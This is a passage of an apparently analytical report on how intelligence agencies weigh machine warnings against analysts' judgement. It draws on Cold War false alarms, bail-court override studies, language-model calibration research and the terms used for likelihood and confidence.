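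The decisive check was possible because the system had two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars track the missile itself, so one natural event is unlikely to fool both. Strategic Air Command could see some of the sensor data directly, as well as the version NORAD had processed. After the June alarms, it told its duty officer to compare the direct data with NORAD's version, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Software could make the same comparison, but on 3 June people, rather than software, noticed that the pattern made no sense.

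People further from the sensors had less information for judging a warning. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call in the middle of the night reporting some 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call reporting 2,200. He had only these numbers and depended on someone else to check them. He was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

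Opinions differ on how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater thought the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because trained people evaluated the data at each step. But in 1985 testimony, the GAO called American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors could have had much worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Both assessments could be right, since the officers did well but were also lucky that the world was fairly calm.

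### Why the famous cases mislead

From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They held four higher-level conferences to assess a threat (the GAO counts five) and none for a confirmed attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have been right every time, so we can't tell from this record whether the staff would have recognised a real attack.

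Few people would have survived to record a nuclear attack that experts had wrongly dismissed. Similar mistakes in conventional war are on record, but people usually remember them as surprise attacks. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching. They telephoned the duty officer, who told them not to worry because he knew American bombers were due from California. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to attack Pearl Harbor.

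That officer did what defenders of human judgement want people to do when he used context that the machine lacked. His context was also true, because the bombers really were on their way. The analyst who dismisses the border alarm because country A holds an exercise every September reasons the same way.

Secrecy distorts the sample further. Petrov kept silent for ten years. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a much less famous alarm, on 3 October 1979, when a radar indicated a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. Nobody outside government can say how many similar alarms remain classified, or how often people handled them badly.

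*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts Petrov with a recent failure. According to a CNN report that Keating cites, US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. A human was involved throughout but passed the error on. The CNN report doesn't explain who caught it or how, which is what another agency would most need to know.

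### Why people reject good advice

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In several of their experiments, people had to predict how well business students would do, using information from their applications. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's predictions or a human's, usually their own. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

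In one set of experiments, participants who saw a model make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made similar ones. The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its answers, even slightly. An agency might therefore get more use out of a machine's probability by letting analysts move it a few percentage points than by asking them to accept or reject it. For a rare attack, though, the machine's estimate may be only a few points to begin with, so an adjustment that small could erase it.

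Warning software is especially likely to provoke this reaction because the analyst at the border sees every false alarm it raises. The analyst wrongly expects an attack ten times as often as the software wrongly predicts one, but there is no record of those errors unless someone writes the expectations down. The software can therefore easily get a worse reputation than the analyst, even though it is more accurate.

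Repeated false alarms also make people respond less to any alarm, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss and colleagues gave people a task with an alarm that was right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were true.

This compromise works badly, though it may feel fair. About 8 per cent of the border alarms come before a real attack. If officials raised the alert after a random 8 per cent of alarms, they would raise it before only about 7 of the 90 attacks that the software detects. The alert is a small enough burden to be worth raising after every alarm. If it were too great a burden to justify by an 8 per cent chance of attack, it would never be worth raising on the alarm alone.

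Professionals don't always react this way. A 2009 study by Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no sign that false alerts had made controllers slower to respond to alerts or more likely to ignore them. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, so they could judge each alert separately. Analysts who can't quickly check an alarm have to rely more on the system's reputation.

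By 1979, officials in Washington were showing signs of fatigue with false alerts. After that November's alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

Some experts discount a machine's advice even when they have not seen it fail. In the study by Logg and colleagues described earlier, professional forecasters who worked in US national security lost accuracy by discounting an algorithm's advice. The study is one of the few experiments with people similar to intelligence analysts.

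But the professionals gave little weight to advice from other people either. This suggests that their problem was overconfidence in their own judgement more than dislike of machines. If so, hiding that a warning came from software would do little to help. The sample was small, and the questions were unclassified, so the professionals could not use the secret reporting that might justify their confidence at work.

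### Ninety per cent of judges did worse

Some of the best evidence on what happens when professionals override a machine in their daily work comes from bail courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020 in which 62 judges in a large American city decided whether to release defendants before trial. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence.

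An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

These overrides are difficult to judge because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by studying a court that assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the defendants they released behaved much as that whole group would have. From this, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate just for being more lenient.

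At the same release rates, the judges' choices led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (15 per cent) higher than the algorithm's would have. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent beat it. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Judges may care about something other than the average rate of misconduct, such as preventing violent crime, but the researchers found similar results when they repeated the analysis for violent offences alone, for missed court dates alone, and for defendants of different races, ages and charges. These checks don't rule out every other motive, but they make poor prediction the more likely explanation.

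The successful judges differed from the others mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also put too much weight on details such as an address in another state. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, had similar years of experience, and treated the information in the algorithm in much the same way.

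Recent events also affected the weaker judges more. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, these judges became much more likely to detain people whom the algorithm rated as low-risk. The additional detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct. An analyst who has just seen a surprise attack in another region might respond to the next border alarm in the same way.

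Selecting only the people who override well would be hard. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but even with about 600 cases per judge, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. The successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that finding comes from one court and is a poor basis for choosing intelligence analysts.

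### Job applicants and faulty risk scores

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar pattern in hiring. They studied companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions hired employees who left sooner. If the managers had been using good private information, their employees should have been better. Length of employment is only one sign of a good hire, but reducing turnover was a main purpose of the test.

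Child-welfare staff did better in a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020). In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. For a time, a technical fault made the software calculate some scores from wrong data. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the ones displayed. Screeners were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

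The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The study shows that their decisions departed from wrong scores, but not that children were safer as a result.

### Faulty machines and working ones

These cases suggest that people are better at noticing that a machine has malfunctioned than at improving on one that is working. The screeners and the officers of June 1980 caught faults, and both groups could look at the original information. The bail judges and hiring managers mostly second-guessed systems that were working as designed, and the radar in Hawaii was also working.

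This pattern comes from a handful of very different studies and stories, and it has exceptions. In March 1980 American sensors correctly detected four missiles launched by a Soviet submarine force, one of which appeared to threaten the United States. Officers had to judge what the launch meant, and rightly concluded that there was no attack. The best bail judges also improved on a working algorithm.

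Still, the distinction is useful at the border. If the analyst opens the image and finds combine harvesters where the software counted tanks, the analyst has a strong reason to reject the alarm, and another person can check it in seconds. If the vehicles are tanks and the analyst thinks country A is bluffing, the override is closer to the kind that usually failed in court. The analyst would need a fact as decisive as the broken leg in Meehl's example to justify much confidence in it.

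Overrides also depend on who will take the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit algorithmic recommendation in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation can reduce the blame a judge faces if a released defendant commits a crime.

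Public pressure can reduce overrides without improving decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. After a publicised intelligence failure, analysts would probably also start passing more machine warnings to their superiors. A fall in overrides would then be poor evidence that they had learned to use the software better.

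### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI working together did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The paper pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many agencies plan to let the machine advise and the analyst decide on the assumption that the pair will be better than either alone, which these experiments did not show on average.

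The results depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on detecting fake reviews in which AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. When people made the final decision with the AI's help, they were right 69 per cent of the time. In a bird identification test, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. People seem to be better at deciding when to trust a machine if they are better than it at the task.

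"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because an agency has to know whether the analyst or the software is better. Without a record for either, it can't simply choose the better one, and a combination that beats the analyst alone may be a reasonable choice. The losses were also concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed more gains. Warning involves both, since somebody writes the assessment and somebody decides whether to issue it.

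The experiments are old by AI standards. Current systems are more accurate, but that doesn't necessarily make analysts and software work better together. If the software becomes more accurate than the analyst on a type of question, the meta-analysis suggests that giving the analyst the final say is more likely to reduce accuracy.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same experiments and argues that most of them gave participants little chance to learn. Combinations of people and AI did relatively better in experiments where participants were told after each case whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI tended to help when participants also received this feedback, and to go with worse results when they didn't. The experiments may have differed in other ways too, but the lack of feedback is a plausible explanation, because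 people can't learn when to distrust a machine if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

The re-analysis also points out that independent human and AI judgements usually do better when combined statistically. The difficulty seems to arise mainly when a person sees the machine's answer and has to decide what to do with it.

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how this can happen among experts. An accurate AI system did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average. Its probabilities helped when they were close to 0 or 100 per cent but did harm when they were in the middle, where the radiologists would have done better relying on their own reading. The patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help them.

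Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct their errors in using AI, it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or the radiologist than to both. A hospital can divide cases this way because it has thousands of similar X-rays and can find out which ones the AI handles well. An intelligence agency could perhaps do the same for counting vehicles, but it has no comparable set of cases for deciding whether a president is bluffing.

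### What carries over to intelligence

Analysts may have better grounds for overriding a machine than bail judges do. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. An analyst may have a secret source and ten years' knowledge of country A. The successful judges and the radiologists benefited from relevant information that the machine lacked, and intelligence agencies exist to collect such information. It would be a mistake to assume that 90 per cent of analysts would do worse than their software.

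An analyst would also be wrong to assume that they are in the successful 10 per cent, because intelligence work offers few chances to find out. A typical judge in the bail study made about 110 overrides in less than three and a half years, while the border analyst would dismiss the machine's alarm about eleven times in that period. An attack would follow one of these dismissals only about once in fifteen years, so an analyst could retire without learning that dismissing the alarms was dangerous.

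Acting on a warning also makes it harder to tell whether the warning was right, because the response may itself prevent the attack. Courts cannot observe what the defendants they detain would have done if released, but they can estimate it because many judges handle similar cases assigned almost at random. Without random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. A warning office with one analyst per country would be left with a similarly useless range.

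The bail algorithm also had no opponent trying to make judges ignore it, whereas an enemy can create false alarms to make analysts ignore a warning system. Egypt repeatedly massed troops for exercises before October 1973, when it used another exercise to cover its real attack on Israel. After the June 1980 alarms, Hart and Goldwater asked a related question, whether the officers who handled the bad data so well could have dealt with a real attack that began with bad data. The officers would already have been looking for a faulty chip when signs of the real attack appeared.

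## How to express the confidence of a machine and of an analyst

When a machine and an analyst disagree, an official often has only a number and a phrase to compare. The software's output might be "0.9", while the analyst has written "unlikely, moderate confidence". "Unlikely" is a probability, "moderate confidence" describes the evidence for it, and 0.9 may be neither a probability nor a description of the evidence, though all three are easily read as measures of the same thing.

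### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is the stated probability that an event will happen or that a claim is true. Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgement is, given its sources and reasoning. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for British analysts. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that confidence can also indicate how easily a judgement might change.

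Suppose an analyst puts the chance that country A will attack this month at 10 per cent. If the estimate rests on this morning's images, intercepted orders and two sources with good records, confidence is high. If the images are three weeks old and the only source is new, the analyst might still say 10 per cent, but with low confidence. One good report could then raise the low-confidence estimate to 40 per cent, but would hardly change the high-confidence estimate.

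Confidence matters less when a decision can't wait. In the border example, an estimate of 10 per cent justifies the alert even if the evidence is weak, because the alert takes few resources. Low confidence is mainly a reason for officials to collect more information before they do something that takes many resources or is hard to reverse.

Some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense. According to a National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, it would be nonsensical to write of two imaginary countries that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then state low confidence. This is presumably because nobody should be nearly certain on weak evidence. A very low likelihood, however, can reasonably come with low confidence. An analyst who knew nothing about tomorrow could still reasonably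 put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, because attacks are rare.

### Seven bands of likelihood

American analysts follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. When they express a likelihood, they must use one of two sets of seven terms, and the directive strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. British analysts use PHIA's Probability Yardstick, which also has seven bands.

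| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
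| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. The British bands also have gaps between them, and no term covers a chance of exactly 50 per cent.

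The two scales can give different impressions of the same estimate. When the border software and the analyst both warned of an attack, the chance of one was 42 per cent. That is "unlikely" on the American scale and "a realistic possibility" on the British one.

Neither scale works well for rare events. When the software raised an alarm and the analyst dissented, the chance of attack was 2 per cent, about twenty times the normal risk. On the British scale, both risks are a "remote chance". The American scale starts at 1 per cent, so it has no term for the normal risk. An official deciding whether to raise the alert needs the number, or at least the comparison with a normal day. Directive 203 has no rule against adding a number to the required term, and the British analytical standards in PHIA (2025) allow other ways of expressing probability if the analyst explains them.

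Under Directive 203, a report that uses a confidence level also "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence. A hurried reader of a sentence like "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only "high confidence" and "attack". According to the National Intelligence University paper, senior officials had complained about confusing statements of this kind. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of some of the most important products to put the two in separate statements. Directive 203 extended the rule to all the agencies in 2015.

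### What "moderate confidence" means

Under Directive 203, analysts may base their confidence in a judgement on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. But the directive doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

The National Intelligence University paper, which uses information up to April 2019, reports that most agencies had adopted the same three confidence levels but disagreed about the criteria. They all gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how difficult the question was, or whether an enemy might be deceiving them. Most products seemed to be rated "moderate" by default. Readers therefore couldn't assume that "moderate confidence" meant the same thing in any two reports.

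The paper offers four options without choosing one: improve the guidance, rebuild the confidence levels on a firmer basis, replace them, or do nothing. This short discussion paper doesn't count how often each level appeared or test whether the levels were useful. An agency could test this by checking whether its high-confidence judgements needed fewer revisions than its low-confidence ones.

The paper also describes a 1976 experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency used percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in its sources. The agency dropped the scheme, but a similar one would suit comparisons between an analyst and a machine, because readers would not mistake a letter for a probability.

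British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also write a statement explaining what is still uncertain and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence. When they disagree with a machine, this statement is probably more useful than the rating, because an official who reads "low confidence, because our only source is new" can see what to check.

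### Why a score of 0.9 may not mean 90 per cent

Many detectors give each image a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the image looks more like the missile launchers in the training data, so the scores help analysts decide which images to open first. But an agency can only tell whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a launcher by checking how many past images with that score contained one.

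A detector's score can mislead simply because its target is rarer in service than in testing. Suppose engineers test a detector on equal numbers of images with and without launchers, and nine in ten of the images that score 0.9 contain one. In service, only 1 image in 100 shows a launcher. Even if the detector works exactly as it did in the test, with the same likelihood ratio of 9, an image that scores 0.9 now has only an 8 per cent chance of containing a launcher.

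Recalibration can turn the software's score into a probability. An engineer collects past cases with known outcomes, leaving out any used to train the software, then groups them by score and counts how often the event happened in each group. That frequency then replaces the score.

The same method works on probabilities from language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated of the five, with neighbouring groups merged.

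| Average probability from the model | Number of forecasts | How often the event happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 19% |
| 30% | 73 | 34% |
| 50% | 70 | 34% |
| 69% | 53 | 64% |
| 91% | 36 | 69% |

Someone using this model on similar questions should read "91 per cent" as roughly 69 per cent, though the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 53 to 82 per cent because the 91 per cent group contained only 36 forecasts. They should also ignore the difference between 30 and 50 per cent, because events in those two groups happened equally often.

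Engineers usually fit a curve through the past cases instead of using separate groups. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never leads to a lower probability. Nel points out that every such method needs past cases with known outcomes. An agency has far more of these for identifying tanks in images than for predicting invasions.

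Recalibration also goes out of date when the enemy changes its equipment, when launchers become more or less common, or when the agency installs a new version of the software, which may not be better than the old one. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket without letting them search for information. On recent questions, the four Claude models did only slightly better than a forecaster who always gave the average frequency, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. The gap was much larger on the 34 recent questions about geopolitics, where Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.229 and Opus 4.1 had 0.102 (lower is better), though 34 questions are too few to prove much.

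Even a perfectly recalibrated probability reflects the average quality of sources in past cases, so it gives no information about the quality of today's sources. If country A has just started putting out inflatable tanks, the detector may still give an image 0.9, and recalibration based on past frequencies will convert that score to the same probability as last month. Under Directive 203, analysts should consider whether information is old, incomplete or possibly planted, and what access and motives a source has. The score includes none of this, so somebody has to assess it separately.

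### Asking a language model how sure it is

People can ask a language model how confident it is, but its answer is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often it is right. Agencies therefore have to measure whether the stated figure is useful.

The best models do quite well at estimating how likely their answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and having the models give a probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than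 someone who guesses at random and gives each guess a 25 per cent chance of being right. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was right 55 per cent of the time, but it usually put its chance of being right at either about 25 per cent or more than 80 per cent.

Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as what colour a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. The better models mostly treated their answers to these as guesses, giving them about 25 per cent confidence. This ability is valuable in intelligence, where the files often don't contain the answer. But results from one volunteer are weak evidence for how models compare with people, and none of the questions required weighing conflicting reports.

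Models are less well calibrated on harder or more unusual tasks. Nel's test instructed the five models to be calibrated, but 15 to 32 per cent of the answers they gave with more than 90 per cent confidence were wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but that overconfidence grew as questions got harder.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a task about authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to whether the answer was right or was higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so the number depended mainly on which model had produced it. This was a single unusual task, but *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of an unfolding war, also found that some models tended to give probabilities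 of 0.95 or 1.00 where others were more cautious.

A model's overconfidence may come partly from how it was trained. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research by Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while rewarding a model for good answers tends to make it overconfident.

Models also tend to give round numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that 91.4 per cent of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1 per cent for models that reason at length before answering. A model that gives only multiples of 5 has the same problem as the Canadian analysts' ten-point scale, because it has to report a 2 per cent chance of attack as either 0 or 5.

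A report must also make clear what a percentage refers to. Nel asked each model for its confidence that the answer to a question was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50 per cent only once in 300 questions, so it probably reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, including "no". This misunderstanding could explain much of GPT-5.2's poor calibration score, though Nel concludes that long reasoning makes calibration worse. The same mistake would be far more serious in a warning report, where 95 per cent confidence in "no attack" could be mistaken for a 95 per cent chance of attack.

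Asking a model for words instead of numbers also causes problems. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability they associated with each of eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher probabilities. "Possible" averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. When a model writes "unlikely", a human reader may therefore imagine a lower risk than the model would state as a number. It would be safer to get a number from the model, recalibrate it if possible, and look up the official term in the table.

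### Asking the same question again

A language model can give different answers to exactly the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the crisis scenarios, each of eight models recommended one of five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of a scenario five times.

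All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Gemini was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72 per cent of prompts, and DeepSeek the least, with 25 per cent. But Gemini also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, so consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious.

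These scenarios had no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues did not test whether human experts would have been more consistent. Numerical forecasts can vary much less when repeated. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96 per cent of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between the responses, and very little from repetition. Having to choose between fixed options may make a model look less consistent than it is, because a small shift can change its answer in a close case.

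An analyst who receives a single probability from a language model can't tell which of these situations applies. The analyst can easily run the question five or ten times and give the middle figure and the range in the report. Sampling several outputs is also a better guide to accuracy than the model's stated confidence, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

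Agreement between runs isn't the same as analytic confidence, because a false report planted in the files may lead every run to the same wrong estimate. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Li and colleagues found that the errors of their six models on recent questions had an average correlation of 0.62, so the models often went wrong on the same questions.

### What officials and analysts need to know

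Few researchers have asked officials what they want to know about machine output. Hughes and colleagues did so for the Alan Turing Institute between June 2023 and January 2024, using interviews, focus groups and the election-security exercise described earlier.

The officials in the exercise examined the AI-based material much more closely than they normally would examine other intelligence. They trusted it more on events than on causes. They saw it as a reason to investigate further but not enough on its own for high-stakes action, and they wanted support from sources that people could interpret. A minority also asked how the model had been trained and how well it had performed before. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others were left out of parts of it. One who admitted knowing little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

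Officials may be less wary now that more of them use AI every day, and people can behave differently in an exercise when researchers are watching. Their uneven technical knowledge is probably a more lasting problem than their wariness, because a report has to be clear to its least technical reader.

Hughes and colleagues recommended that PHIA develop standard terms for describing AI's limitations, and guidance on when a report should disclose that analysts used AI. They wanted the main text to be understandable without technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance available on request. They also called for training, short expert briefings before major decisions, and formal accreditation of AI systems.

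One of their suggestions could add to the confusion. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which would help them choose both the likelihood term and the wording on analytic confidence. Officials would then have to distinguish this kind of "confidence" from the existing one. "Track record" would be a clearer name, because the rating would describe the model's general record, which may have little to do with the quality of today's evidence.

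Participants in the study generally thought that most finished reports need only mention that AI was used, since the analyst has already allowed for its limitations. That may be enough when the analyst's judgement matches the machine's output, but when the two differ, an official can't weigh the output without knowing what it was and where it came from.

Neither Directive 203 nor the public British guidance of March 2025 mentions AI, although PHIA may have issued internal guidance. The existing rules still partly apply to AI, because Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their "sources, data, and methodologies", and a statistical model is surely a methodology.

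Much less is known about how analysts react to a machine's uncertainty. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviews the research and describes a planned study in which analysts at four US national laboratories would comment on different ways of displaying that uncertainty. The interviews had not yet taken place, so the report has no findings of its own about analysts. In one study it reviews, intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to probabilities in words than in pictures, but inconsistent with both.

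Dreslin and Baweja also conclude from earlier work that people benefit most when they learn why a system is uncertain. They distinguish uncertainty that more information could reduce from randomness that it could not. Another satellite image might show where the division's ammunition is, but it won't settle whether country A will attack if its president hasn't yet decided.

A report of a disagreement should therefore use the same event and period for both estimates, keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, and identify the evidence that only one side had. The following paragraph is invented, and uses the American terms:

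> **INVENTED EXAMPLE, 14 September.** Country A is very unlikely (about 10 per cent) to attack country B with ground forces before 14 October. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it depends heavily on one new source, who reported last week that the division had handed in its ammunition. A statistical model based on satellite counts of vehicles and fuel trucks gives a higher estimate of 30 per cent ("unlikely") for the same event and period. Of 40 past build-ups with similar scores, 12 ended in an attack, but most of those involved other countries. The estimates differ mainly because the model does not use human reporting, including the source's report about the ammunition. If the source is wrong, our estimate would be close to the model's. We expect new images of the ammunition depot on Thursday and will revise this judgement then.

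## Who decides what reaches decision-makers

An official can weigh a disagreement between a machine and an analyst only if someone passes it on. Before a machine warning about country A reaches a minister, it has to get past an engineer's setting, a queue, an analyst, at least one reviewer and a briefer. Any of these can stop it, sometimes without the person responsible knowing.

### Five places where a warning can stop

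The details differ between agencies, but the route usually looks something like this:

| Point | Who controls it | How a warning stops there | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | Engineers, the vendor and whoever approved the setting | The score falls just short, so there is no alarm | None, unless the software stores low scores |
| Triage queue | A shift supervisor, or software that ranks alarms | Nobody opens the alarm | A list of unopened alarms, if anyone reads it |
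| Analyst | The specialist on that country | The analyst judges the alarm to be false | Perhaps a click, perhaps a written reason |
| Reviewer | Managers, editors and other agencies | The warning disappears from the draft, or shrinks to a clause | Earlier drafts |
| Briefer | The person who presents the day's intelligence | Other subjects take up the time | The written brief, but rarely a note of what the briefer skipped |

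The threshold is the hardest of these to see from outside. If the software raises an alarm at 150 vehicles, nobody later in the reporting chain learns of a count of 149. The engineer who chose 150 may work for a contractor and never have met the analyst.

Even with a well-chosen alarm threshold, warnings can go unseen if analysts don't have time to open every alarm. Suppose an office uses software like the border system to watch 1,000 sites. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it gets about ten false alarms a day. If analysts can open only five alarms a day, in an order unrelated to how dangerous each one is, they miss about half the real warnings. The software still detects 90 per cent of attacks, but analysts see the warning for only about 45 per cent. Ranking the alarms by score would help, although attacks that look unlike the training data would tend to end up at the bottom.

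Human warnings can get lost in similar ways. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The US military was using AI to select targets on a large scale. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the military had missed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and that its computer systems did not exchange information. The note never reached anyone who could stop the strike.

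Filtering has benefits too, because most alarms are false. In the earlier example, the border system raises 1,089 alarms in 100,000 days, and 90 of them precede an attack. Suppose the queue, the analyst, the reviewer and the briefer each let through 90 per cent of the true alarms and half of the false ones, and that their errors are independent. The official would receive about 59 true warnings and 62 false ones, so each warning would mean a 49 per cent chance of attack, up from 8 per cent without filtering. But the official would get no warning of 41 attacks in 100, up from 10.

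Whether that is a good trade depends on what the official would do with the warning. At the costs assumed earlier, raising the border alert after every alarm would save about 7.9 billion, compared with about 5.8 billion if it were raised only after filtered warnings. A measure that is justified only when the chance of attack is at least 25 per cent should wait for a filtered warning, because a raw alarm does not indicate a chance that high. The officer who controls the alert should therefore hear about an alarm early, while a minister who might evacuate a town can wait for the other checks.

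No agency has published figures like these for its own reporting, and most agencies probably could not calculate them, because they would need to know what happened after the warnings that each person dropped.

### The report about a Chinese ship

The false report mentioned earlier, which claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, spread much further than it should have. It circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

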